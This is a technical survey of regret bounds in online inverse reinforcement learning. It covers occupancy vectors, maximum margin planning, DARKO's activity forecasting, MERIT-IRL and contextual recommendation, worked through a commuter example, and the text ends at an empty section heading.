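# Regret bounds for learning reward functions from sequential decisions

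## Rewards, decisions and regret: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what reward someone was pursuing from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. It works much less well for driving across a city, because hardly anyone can write down how many minutes a quiet street is worth, even though many people make that trade every morning.

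Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had worked for more than a decade on nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice", as Rawat and Rust recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields. The largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

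The learner watches the decisions of a person or agent called the demonstrator. In the online version of the problem, these decisions arrive one at a time, and the learner has to commit itself before each one. The true reward is the fixed function, hidden from the learner, that is assumed to lie behind the decisions. Researchers judge the learner by its regret, which is how much worse it did in total than some standard of comparison. The choice of standard matters a great deal.

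### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a driver, the state might be the current junction and the time of day, and the action might be the next turn. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

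A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or assigns a probability to each action there. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Finding an optimal policy for a fully specified MDP is well understood, though it sometimes takes a great deal of computation. In IRL, the learner is not given the reward. It typically knows the rest of the MDP, and it observes either the demonstrator's policy or samples of behaviour under that policy.

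### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses an expert's routes across a city as its example and describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy. The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behavior. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no sequence of experiments can rule out this reward.

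Another problem is scale. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's value without changing their ranking, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the demonstrator cares a lot or a little. Researchers easily handle this by fixing the length of the reward vector by convention, a remedy that *Inverse Optimization* (2021) also describes.

A subtler family comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. For example, if Φ is 5 at a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, a driver who crosses the bridge gets a bonus of 4.5 on arriving and a penalty of 5 on leaving, one step later. Discounted to the moment of arrival, the penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel. Over a whole journey, every intermediate term cancels in this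 way, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Each policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the corresponding result for demonstrators whose choices are partly random.

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. A learner often estimates one reward for each state and action. The shaping term in that reward is averaged over the states that may follow the action, so it depends on the old environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards that were indistinguishable in the old environment may produce different behaviour in a new one.

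Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the demonstrator's policy from its rivals as widely as possible. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the demonstrator's reward, but it finds a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's own, as measured by that unknown reward. Regret against a demonstrator is based on a similar idea. It measures the value of the learner's choices, so a wrong reward adds no regret if it leads to good choices.

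### From policies to menus

The loops and probabilities in an MDP make regret bounds awkward to prove, but a change of variables removes most of the difficulty.

Follow a policy and record how much discounted time it spends in each state. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect these figures in a state-occupancy vector η, whose entry for state s is

η(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × P(the state at step t is s), summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

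The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. Now write the reward as a vector r with one entry per state, and scale the policy's value by the same factor. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over states, of r(s) times the probability of being in s at that step. Adding up over steps first and over states afterwards gives

value = Σ r(s) η(s) = r · η,

the inner product of the two vectors. The reward now sits entirely in r, and everything to do with the policy and the environment sits in η.

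For example, suppose a driver chooses at each step between a fast road, which yields a reward of 0.6, and a comfortable road, which yields 0.8, with γ = 0.5. Always picking the fast road gives occupancy (1, 0) and value 0.6, while always picking the comfortable road gives (0, 1) and 0.8. Alternating between them, fast road first, gives occupancy (2/3, 1/3), so the inner product is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.667. The discounted rewards for the same journey, 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 + …, add up to about 1.333, and multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives the same value.

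Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a vector from a menu. The environment fixes which occupancy vectors are on the menu, and the best item is the one with the largest inner product with the reward. If the best policy has occupancy η* and the learner's policy has η, the learner falls short by r · (η* − η). Amin and colleagues study a person who faces one task after another. Each task has its own environment, hence its own menu, while the person's underlying reward stays put. (They also let each task add a known reward of its own, for parking the car, say, on top of the hidden one for driving decently.)

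Such menus can be enormous. With thirty states and two actions in each, there are 2³⁰ policies that pick one action per state, which is over a billion. But the main bound that Amin and colleagues prove depends only on the number of entries in each vector, not on the number of items, and the vectors can be short. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features of a state, such as speed, comfort and tolls, each vector needs only d entries, one for the discounted average of each feature along the way. This d is the dimension in most regret bounds for linear rewards.

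The reduction requires the learner to know the environment's transition probabilities, which it needs to construct the menu. Picking the best item for a given reward still means solving the MDP. The learner must also see the demonstrator's occupancy vector, but a real log holds a limited number of journeys, from which the learner can only estimate that vector. Where these conditions hold, a theorem about linear menus also applies to sequential decisions, so much of the relevant literature never mentions states.

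### A commuter with two routes

In a simpler version of the driving example, a commuter makes a single choice each morning, weighing speed and comfort by hidden weights (0.6, 0.8). The two routes are (1, 0), which is fast and unpleasant, and (0, 1), which is slow and pleasant. The first is worth 0.6 to the commuter and the second 0.8, so the commuter takes the second. A learner that believes the weights are (0.8, 0.6) recommends the first route, which is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 less to the commuter.

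*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) describes the general protocol, known as contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimization. In each round the learner sees a menu, which may differ from earlier ones, recommends the item that is best under its current weights, and then sees what the demonstrator picked.

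The learner never observes the 0.2, only that the commuter took (0, 1) when (1, 0) was available, which means that comfort weighs at least as much as speed. Weights of (0.1, 0.9) and (6, 8) fit that choice as well as (0.6, 0.8) does. A different menu might rule out (0.1, 0.9), but no menu can distinguish (0.6, 0.8) from (6, 8), because only the direction of the weights affects the choice.

### Regret, in total and on average

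Online learning studies learners that must act in every round and improve as they go. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, presents it as a repeated game. In round t, the learner commits to a prediction wₜ, incurs a loss ℓₜ(wₜ) and receives some feedback. The rounds need not resemble one another, and an adversary may even choose the losses to do as much harm as possible.

On those terms a low total loss is too much to ask for. Orabona's first example is a game of guessing a secret number between 0 and 1, with the squared error as the loss. If the numbers happen to alternate between 0 and 1, the best constant guess is ½, and it pays 0.25 in every round. A learner that also pays 0.25 per round has done about as well as one could hope, and its loss alone does not show this. So theorists subtract the loss of a comparator u, the standard that the learner has to match:

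regret after T rounds = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u).

Orabona traces the idea to the statistician Savage, who applied it to single decisions in 1951 and disliked the word "regret" as too "charged with emotion". Hannan extended it to repeated games in 1957. "Regret" can also mean a model of human preferences or a criterion for choosing what to ask a person. Villin (2024), for example, uses it to select the environment for the next demonstration. Both differ from the quantity defined above.

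Average regret is regret divided by T. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret against every fixed comparator tends to zero or below as the rounds go on. (It can fall below zero because the learner may change its prediction from round to round, while a fixed comparator may not.) The name oversells the property a little, since the total can keep growing for ever. Orabona shows that a simple method called online gradient descent has regret of at most 2√T when the predictions lie in a ball of radius 1 and the losses have slopes of at most 1. A learner whose regret sits exactly at that limit fares as follows:

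| Rounds T | Total regret 2√T | Average regret 2/√T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

If the commuter loses 0.2 on each wrong recommendation, a total regret of 200 means 1,000 bad mornings out of the first 10,000. By the millionth morning there have been 10,000 bad ones, or one in a hundred. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the standard conclusion that when total regret grows more slowly than T, the learner does as well on average as the best fixed decision in hindsight. The average doesn't show when the bad mornings occur. A horizon-free bound is stronger still, because it keeps the total below a fixed limit however long the learner runs.

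Economists also use regret to evaluate learning algorithms. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a method for choosing among k actions with payoffs between 0 and h, whose expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For two routes, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 mornings, the bound is about 0.017. Hartline's learner observes the payoff of every action after each round, whereas the IRL learner in the commuter example observes only which route the commuter took. The IRL learner therefore cannot compute its own regret, so a proof is needed to be confident that the regret is small.

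### The candidate comparators

Because the true value of an action cannot be observed, researchers often use a prediction loss, which measures from the data how badly a candidate reward explains an observed decision. A common choice is the highest value the candidate assigns to any item on the menu, minus the value it assigns to the item the demonstrator chose. For the candidate (0.8, 0.6) and the commuter's choice of (0, 1), this is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It equals the shortfall here only because the two sets of weights mirror each other.

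The comparators in use are these:

| Comparator | Unit of account | What the learner has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed reward in hindsight | Prediction loss | The lowest total that any single reward estimate could have reached over all T rounds |
| True reward | Prediction loss | The total that the true reward incurs on the same decisions |
| Demonstrator's own choices | Value under the true reward | The worth of the actions the demonstrator took |
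| Best available actions | Value under the true reward | The worth of the best item on each round's menu |
| Best policy | Value under the true reward | What an optimal policy would have earned in the same environment |

If the demonstrator never errs, regret is the same whether it is measured against the demonstrator's choices or the best available actions. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, makes that assumption and defines regret as the total shortfall from the best available actions. But suppose the commuter absent-mindedly takes the fast route one morning, as the learner had recommended. The learner's regret is then zero against the commuter's choice but 0.2 against the best route. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) distinguishes the two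 measures and shows that regret against the best actions equals regret against the demonstrator's choices plus the value the demonstrator gave up.

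## Measuring the learner against the best fixed reward in hindsight

After the last round, a learner can use its own records to compute its regret against the best fixed reward. It fits a single reward to the whole log and subtracts that reward's total prediction loss from its own. The other comparators all require the true reward, so the learner can't compute its regret against them from its records alone.

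This comparator also requires no theory of why the demonstrator chose as they did. The demonstrator may be careless, or may care about things that no feature records. There is still some reward in the learner's class that explains the decisions least badly, and a no-regret learner explains them about as well on average. (That alone puts no limit on the shortfall of the learner's recommendations, which depends on the true reward.)

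### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a method for learning the costs of slopes and vegetation from example routes, so that outdoor robots can choose routes the way a human expert would. Engineers usually set these costs by hand and adjust them after watching the robot. In the online version of the method, each round brings a new map. The learner commits to weights w, plans the best path under them, and then sees the path the expert prefers.

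Write F(p) for the features of a path p, added up along the way, so that w·F(p) is the path's value. Let m(p) count the places on p that the expert's path p* avoids. The prediction loss is then

max over p of [w·F(p) + m(p)] − w·F(p*).

The term m(p) requires the expert's path to have a higher reward than every other path, by a margin that grows with the difference between the paths. This rules out the all-zero reward, which would otherwise fit any behaviour, because the loss at w = 0 is the largest m(p) on the map.

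With m = 1 for the fast route that the commuter did not take, the wrong weights (0.8, 0.6) in the commuter example have a loss of 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The true weights (0.6, 0.8) still have a loss of 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, because they separate the routes by only 0.2. Scaling the true weights to (3, 4) increases the separation to 1 and reduces the loss to zero. When the demonstrator's preferences are slight, only long weight vectors therefore reach zero loss, and the regret bound depends on the comparator's length.

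The loss is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are each linear in w. A subgradient, which replaces the gradient where the loss has kinks, is F(p̂) − F(p*), where p̂ is the path that attains the maximum. The learner finds p̂ by running an ordinary route planner on a map with adjusted costs. The loss is at least the value of m for the learner's planned path, because that path is worth at least as much as the expert's under w. Keeping the loss low therefore keeps the visible mistakes low.

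Ratliff and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss and take subgradient steps that shrink as 1/(λt). If features have length at most 1 and some w* has no loss on any of the T maps, the learner's mistakes, measured by m, total at most (1 + ln T)/λ + Tλ|w*|². The λ that minimizes this bound gives 2|w*|√(T(1 + ln T)). (The printed version lacks the factor of 2.) For |w*| = 5 and 10,000 maps, the bound is about 3,200, or 0.32 per map.

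Comparing the learner with the best fixed reward in hindsight was supposed to avoid assuming a perfect w*. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) dropped that assumption a year later. Its bound holds for any w*, with that vector's total prediction loss added to the right-hand side. The comparison is slightly uneven because it measures the learner's mistakes with m but the comparator's with the larger convex loss. A reward that ranks every path correctly by a thin margin can still have a large convex loss.

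### DARKO

A decade later, Rhinehart and Kitani (2016) wrote in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier online work was mainly theoretical and had found little application. Their system, DARKO, uses a camera on a person's hat to predict where the person is going. It tracks the wearer's position, detects when they pick up or put down an object, and treats each place where they stop as a goal. Each episode runs from one stop to the next. The lists of states, transitions and goals start empty and grow as the wearer moves about.

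Maximum margin planning produces a best path, but a forecaster needs probabilities. DARKO gets them from a maximum-entropy policy, which favours better actions without ruling out worse ones. It uses "soft" values, which satisfy

Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + V(s′), V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

with V = 0 at the goal. Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and f(s, a) lists the wearer's position, the kind of place where they last stopped, the objects they are holding, and any picking up or putting down.

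Under this policy, the length of the weight vector matters because it reflects how consistently the commuter chooses the same route. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the commuter takes the pleasant route on 55 per cent of mornings, and with (6, 8) on 88 per cent.

The prediction loss for an episode of n decisions is the average negative log-probability of the wearer's actions, −(1/n) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

### The regret bound, step by step

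For each decision, −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) = V(sᵢ) − w·f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁), provided that the action determines the next state. Add these up over the episode, and each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last survive, and the last is zero because the episode ends at a goal. If F_obs stands for the sum of the observed features, then

n × loss = V(s₀) − w·F_obs.

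Unrolling the definition of V gives V(s₀) = log Σ exp(w·F(p)), where the sum is over all paths p from s₀ to a goal. This is a smoothed maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and the loss remains convex because it only subtracts a linear term. The loss has nearly the same form as in maximum margin planning, but with a soft maximum instead of a hard one and no margin.

The gradient of V(s₀) is the average of F(p) over paths, weighted by their probability under the policy. Call it F_exp. Apart from the factor 1/n, the gradient of the loss is F_exp − F_obs: the features the model expected minus the features it saw. If the wearer visits the kitchen more often than the model expected, the kitchen's weight goes up. (The pseudocode in the paper swaps the names of the two counts, which would push the weights the wrong way. The text has them right.)

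Now let u be any fixed weight vector of length at most B. After episode t the learner moves from wₜ to wₜ − αgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient and α the step size. If this takes it outside the ball of radius B, it returns to the nearest point in the ball, which cannot increase its distance from u. Expanding the square gives

|wₜ₊₁ − u|² ≤ |wₜ − u|² − 2α gₜ·(wₜ − u) + α²|gₜ|².

By convexity, the learner's loss in round t exceeds u's by at most gₜ·(wₜ − u). Rearrange the inequality and add up over T episodes. The distances cancel in pairs except at the two ends, and with w₁ = 0 the first is |u|² ≤ B². So

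regret ≤ B²/(2α) + (α/2) Σ |gₜ|².

Rhinehart and Kitani start from a slightly looser version, with α in place of α/2. They assume that both feature counts have entries between 0 and 1, and they bound |gₜ|² by 4d. Choosing α = B/(2√(2Td)) makes each of the two terms B√(2Td), so the regret is at most 2B√(2Td). This bound is larger than necessary. Two such vectors differ by at most 1 in each entry, so |gₜ|² is at most d. Using the version with α/2 and setting α = B/√(Td) then gives a bound of B√(Td), roughly a third as large.

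The proof does not require episodes to resemble each other, so the map can keep growing. Within each round, however, the same loss must apply to wₜ and u.

Random transitions can make the loss non-convex. The V(s′) in the formula for Q becomes an average over possible next states, whereas the next term in the sum contains the value of the state that actually came up. The two cancel on average but not in a single episode. Suppose a traveller either stays at home, for a reward of 0, or takes a bus. Half the time the bus runs straight to the terminus, also worth 0. Otherwise it stops at a junction with two exits, worth w and −w. The bus is then worth Q = ½ log(eʷ + e⁻ʷ). If the traveller takes it and it runs straight through, the loss is log(1 + e^(−Q)). This is about 0.31 at w = −2 and at w = 2, but 0.53 at w = 0, so it is not convex in w. Using V(s₀) − w·F_obs as the loss restores the convexity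 that the proof needs, whatever the transitions, but this loss equals the negative log-probability only on average.

DARKO's table lists a single next state for each state and action, so the bound applies to it, but the bound is loose at the size of the experiment. The first home had nine objects and seven kinds of place, giving 3 + 7 + 9 + 18 = 37 features, and the environments averaged about 40 episodes each. With B = 1, the bound on average regret is 2.7 per decision. The best fixed reward could give the wearer's actions, in geometric mean, up to 15 times the probability that DARKO gave them. The tighter constant reduces this factor to 2.6.

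### What DARKO did in five environments

The data cover about 200 episodes from more than 15 recorded days in two homes, two offices and a laboratory. The wearers followed scripts they had helped write, such as fetching a snack and a plate from the kitchen and eating at the dining table. Rhinehart and Kitani scored each method by the average probability it gave to the wearer's true goal while the wearer was still on the way. They ran every test twice, once with automatic detection of goals and actions and once with labels added by hand. They compared their method with logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a max-margin event detector.

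| Environment | DARKO, automatic | Best rival, automatic | DARKO, hand labels | Best rival, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.524 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.648 |
| Home 2 | 0.378 | 0.299 | 0.683 | 0.563 |
| Office 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Office 2 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Laboratory | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.880 | 0.774 |

DARKO scored highest in every environment, though only narrowly in the second office. Uniform guessing with automatic detection scored between 0.10 and 0.23. In one sequence from the first home, DARKO assigned the bedroom and the kitchen about equal probability until the wearer picked up a mug, then assigned the kitchen a much higher probability.

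These scores do not follow from the regret bound, which compares DARKO only with other weights on the same features. To measure regret, Rhinehart and Kitani fitted the best fixed weights after the last episode and plotted DARKO's average regret against them, which approached zero in all five environments. The curves were rougher with automatic detection, partly because false goals in the second office split the recording into extra episodes.

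### From past episodes to a fresh one

Low average regret is a guarantee about past episodes. If the episodes are drawn independently from one distribution, an argument called online-to-batch conversion extends the guarantee to the next episode.

Let L(w) be the expected loss of weights w on a fresh episode. The learner chose wₜ before it saw episode t, so its loss in that round is, on average, L(wₜ). Now take the mean w̄ of all the weight vectors it used. By convexity, L(w̄) is at most the average of the L(wₜ). And by the definition of regret, the learner's average loss exceeds that of any fixed u by at most the average regret. Putting these together,

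expected L(w̄) ≤ L(u) + expected regret / T.

Ratliff and colleagues give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the averaged weights is at most the learner's average observed loss over T episodes plus √((2/T) log(1/δ)). With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.08. They point out that the guarantee applies to the averaged weights, not the final ones.

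Episodes from one person's day are unlikely to be independent. In DARKO, each episode begins where the previous one ended, and somebody who has just eaten is less likely to head for the kitchen. The conversion assumes independence, so it doesn't cover such data as it stands.

### Noisy decisions

Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, allow for decisions that are noisy, suboptimal or even outside the menu. Their learner predicts a decision, say how much of each product a shopper will buy at today's prices, and its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and what it then observes. The update is "implicit". Instead of following a gradient, the learner picks the parameter θ that minimises

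½|θ − θₜ|² + ηₜ × (loss of θ on the latest observation),

where the step size ηₜ shrinks as 1/√t. The first term keeps the estimate near its old value, and the second pulls it towards the new evidence.

The regret grows no faster than √T if the demonstrator's problem always has a single, well-defined optimum that moves smoothly with θ, and if the loss is convex. Convexity is a demanding condition. For example, a shopper may want to buy θ units of something but be unable to buy fewer than zero. If the learner observes a purchase of 1, the loss is 1 at θ = −1, 1 at θ = 0 and 0 at θ = 1, so it is not convex. Dong and colleagues explicitly assume such cases away. Their shopping simulation has non-negative quantities and a budget, so the theorem does not automatically cover it.

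The simulation still worked well, with ten products, 1,000 rounds, and uniform noise of up to 0.25 either way on each quantity. The learner's average loss settled at about 0.208, which is the total variance of the noise. No predictor could do better, because the noise is independent of everything the learner is given. So average regret can go to zero even though average loss stays near 0.208.

### Rewards that are not linear

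If the reward is a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in its parameters θ. Even with the full log in hand, finding the best fixed reward may be intractable, and gradient descent carries no general guarantee of approaching it. Researchers then often fall back on local regret:

Σₜ |average of ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) over rounds i up to t|².

This measure sums, over all rounds, the squared norm of the gradient of the average loss so far, evaluated at the learner's current parameters. When the sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the gradient is close to zero in most rounds, so a small change to the parameters would hardly have improved the fit to past data.

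This formula contains no comparison reward, so local regret can be zero even when the fit is terrible. Suppose a tiny network values the pleasant route at a × b and the fast one at 0, and starts with a = b = 0. The commuter takes the pleasant route every morning. The loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)), and its slope in each parameter is proportional to the other parameter. Both slopes are therefore zero at the start, and gradient descent never changes a or b. After 1,000 mornings the local regret is 0, but the ordinary regret against a = b = 3 is about 693, because the learner has given each route probability 1/2 every morning.

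### Learning before the trajectory ends

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) uses local regret for a harder version of the online problem. Its algorithm, MERIT-IRL, updates the reward after each action in a single ongoing trajectory, whereas DARKO updates it after each complete episode. One of the paper's examples is inferring where a gunman in a building is heading, in time to evacuate people.

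A standard IRL update compares the demonstrator's whole trajectory with one that the learner's policy generates, and here the demonstrator's is unfinished. MERIT-IRL lets its own current policy carry on from the demonstrator's latest state and action, joins this simulated ending to the observed beginning, and compares the result with a trajectory simulated from the start. The obvious alternative compares only the two beginnings, which ignores any later reward the demonstrator may be working towards. To save time, each round makes one improvement to the policy and takes one gradient step on the reward. And since a single trajectory is very little data, a penalty keeps θ near a starting point θ̄ learned beforehand from related tasks. The loss in round t is

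ℓₜ(θ) = γᵗ × [−log π(aₜ | sₜ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ̄|²],

where π is the soft-optimal policy for the reward with parameters θ.

Liu and Zhu assume that the reward varies smoothly with θ and that the influence of the starting state fades quickly. Under these assumptions, they prove that expected local regret grows no faster than √T log T for general rewards, and that expected regret grows no faster than log T for linear rewards.

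The factor γᵗ makes both results much weaker than they look. Liu and Zhu show that their parameters stay within a fixed distance of θ̄, and their proof also relies on log π being bounded. Each loss is then at most Kγᵗ for some constant K, so the losses over an infinitely long trajectory add up to at most K/(1 − γ). With finitely many actions no loss is negative, so regret cannot exceed K/(1 − γ) either. This holds for any learner whose parameters stay in that region, including one that never moves from θ̄. Local regret is also bounded by a constant. If each gradient has length at most Gγⁱ, the average over t + 1 rounds has length at most G/((1 − γ)(t + 1)), and the squares of these averages add up to less than 1.65 G²/(1 − γ)². A bound that grows with T is weaker than these constants once the trajectory is long. It is unlikely to be stronger on short trajectories, because the coefficient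 of log T contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99.

The theorems therefore give no information about growth in T beyond what the discounting already guarantees. The proof does contain a useful result about computation. Although the policy is improved only once per round, the average gap between its log-probabilities and those of a policy fully solved for the current reward shrinks as 1/√t. The appendix also uses an intermediate loss without the factor γᵗ, for which a regret bound would be more informative. But that step treats each estimate of θ as independent of the data that produced it, so it does not establish such a bound.

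The experiments give better reasons to take the method seriously. Liu and Zhu used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an unknown target speed, and trained θ̄ on 50 related tasks. Over ten test tasks, MERIT-IRL's final policy scored −215 on average under the true reward, against −182 for the demonstrator and −209 for a method that had the complete trajectory from the start. The score fell to −387 without the pull towards θ̄ and to −548 with the naive comparison of beginnings, so the simulated endings seem to matter more than the prior experience. MERIT-IRL was already close to the demonstrator after 400 of the 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the later steps carry less than 2 per cent of the weight in the regret, so the regret barely depends on how good the learner is from then on.

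Results were similar for a simulated investor trading the 30 Dow Jones stocks over 2021, where MERIT-IRL caught up after 140 of 252 trading days. In the gunman simulation, its policy always reached the right destination once MERIT-IRL had seen 80 of 140 steps. Apart from the reward, all of these tests resembled the tasks used to learn θ̄, and the robot's target speeds were well within its training range.

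### When the best fixed reward fits badly

The main objection to this comparator is that matching the best fixed reward means little if that reward explains the behaviour badly. Suppose the commuter takes the pleasant route when it rains and the fast one when it doesn't, and it rains on half of all mornings. With only speed and comfort as features, no fixed weights predict the route better than even odds, which give a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per morning. A learner that always predicts even odds therefore has zero regret.

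Part of the reply is that this need not mislead anyone, because we can compute the comparator's own loss. With two routes to choose from, a loss of 0.69 per morning is no better than a coin toss. The bound that Ratliff and colleagues proved in 2007 explicitly includes the comparator's loss. Dong and colleagues likewise guarantee only that the average loss will approach the lowest that the chosen model permits.

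The other part is to enlarge the class of rewards. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended maximum margin planning with a procedure that builds new features by ordinary classification or regression, and applied it to outdoor navigation and legged robots. In DARKO's first home, with hand labels, the average probability of the true goal rose from 0.674 when the reward depended on position alone to 0.851 with the full set of features. In the laboratory the extra features made no real difference (0.886 against 0.880). Adding features also raises DARKO's regret bound, which grows with the square root of d.

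The learner can't tell from the loss alone whether new features are worth looking for. When the only features are speed and comfort, the loss is 0.69 both for a commuter who tosses a coin each morning and for one who decides by the weather. Adding rain to the features lowers the loss only for the commuter who decides by the weather.

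## Measuring the learner against the demonstrator's own choices

A learner can explain past decisions almost perfectly and still give bad advice every day, even when some reward in its class fits the demonstrator exactly. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018) construct such a case in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, and it is easily adapted to the commuter. Suppose the commuter cares only about comfort, so the true weights are (0, 1), and the pleasant route is always (0, 1). The fast route's speed rises each morning from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2. Every evening the learner refits its weights to the whole log and finds weights that explain every choice so far but value that day's two routes equally. The next morning the fast route is slightly faster, so the learner recommends it, although it is worth 0 to the commuter and the pleasant route is worth 1.

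The shortfall is therefore 1 every morning. The prediction loss depends on how much the fast route improved overnight, and it shrinks so quickly that its total never reaches 1.5. (The paper calculates a prediction loss that stays high because it treats every improvement as ½.) The true weights have no prediction loss, so this learner's regret against the best fixed reward also stays below 1.5.

### Counting in the demonstrator's terms

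The alternative is to count what the demonstrator would lose by taking the advice. In round t the learner recommends yₜ, the best item on the menu under its estimate wₜ, and the demonstrator then chooses xₜ, the best item under the true weights w*. The learner never sees a reward. Its regret is

Σ w*·(xₜ − yₜ).

Nothing restricts how the menus arise. An adversary may pick each one after looking at the learner's current estimate.

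*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a route service such as Google Maps, which suggests a route and records which one the user takes. The user does not report how much they enjoyed the drive. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) gives a medical example, in which a system recommends treatments to a junior doctor and a senior doctor later notes what they would have done. The clinic may never learn whether the treatment worked, so the senior doctor's decision is the only feedback.

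Bärmann and colleagues point out that the menus may make it impossible for the learner to find the true weights. If no item on any menu offers any speed, weights of (0.99, 0.01) lead to choices exactly as good as (0, 1) does, so a standard based on the weights would penalise a learner whose recommendations are flawless. Sakaue describes a different problem with prediction loss, which a learner can make arbitrarily small by shrinking wₜ without changing any recommendation. The shortfall avoids both problems, but it is a demanding standard only if the demonstrator chooses well.

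### Bounding a quantity that the learner never sees

The learner cannot compute its shortfall, but two facts are enough to bound it. The choice is optimal under the true weights and the recommendation is optimal under the estimate, so

w*·(xₜ − yₜ) ≥ 0 and wₜ·(yₜ − xₜ) ≥ 0.

The first quantity is the shortfall and the second is the prediction loss. Write gₜ = yₜ − xₜ for the recommendation minus the choice. Adding the two quantities gives (wₜ − w*)·gₜ, and since neither is negative,

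shortfall in round t ≤ (wₜ − w*)·gₜ.

The learner has access to wₜ and gₜ but not w*. It can still use online gradient descent, whose guarantee holds against every fixed vector at once, including w*. The learner treats w·gₜ as its loss and, like DARKO, takes gradient steps of size α within a ball, here the unit ball.

Suppose that w* and all the menu items lie in the unit ball. The argument that bounded DARKO's regret applies again and gives

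Σ (wₜ − w*)·gₜ ≤ |w*|²/(2α) + (α/2) Σ |gₜ|².

Here |w*| is at most 1. Two points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart, so |gₜ|² is at most 4 and the right-hand side is at most 1/(2α) + 2αT. Setting α = 1/(2√T) makes each term √T, so the total shortfall is at most 2√T. This guarantee does not apply to the refitting learner in the opening example because that learner keeps only the prediction loss small. The sum (wₜ − w*)·gₜ also includes the shortfall and is at least 1 every morning for that learner.

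The original commuter has true weights (0.6, 0.8), and the learner estimates them as (0.8, 0.6). The learner recommends (1, 0) and the commuter takes (0, 1), so gₜ = (1, −1). The shortfall and the prediction loss are both 0.2, and their sum equals (0.2, −0.2)·(1, −1) = 0.4. A step of 0.15 moves the estimate to (0.65, 0.75), so the learner now recommends the pleasant route. The squared distance from the true weights falls from 0.08 to 0.005.

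On this menu the learner now recommends the route the commuter chooses, so gₜ is zero and the estimate does not change, though it is still slightly wrong. If roadworks reduce the pleasant route to (0, 0.8), that route is worth 0.64 to the commuter and the fast one 0.6, but the learner values the pleasant route at 0.6 and the fast one at 0.65. It therefore recommends the fast route, loses 0.04 and updates again.

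### The first algorithms and their tests

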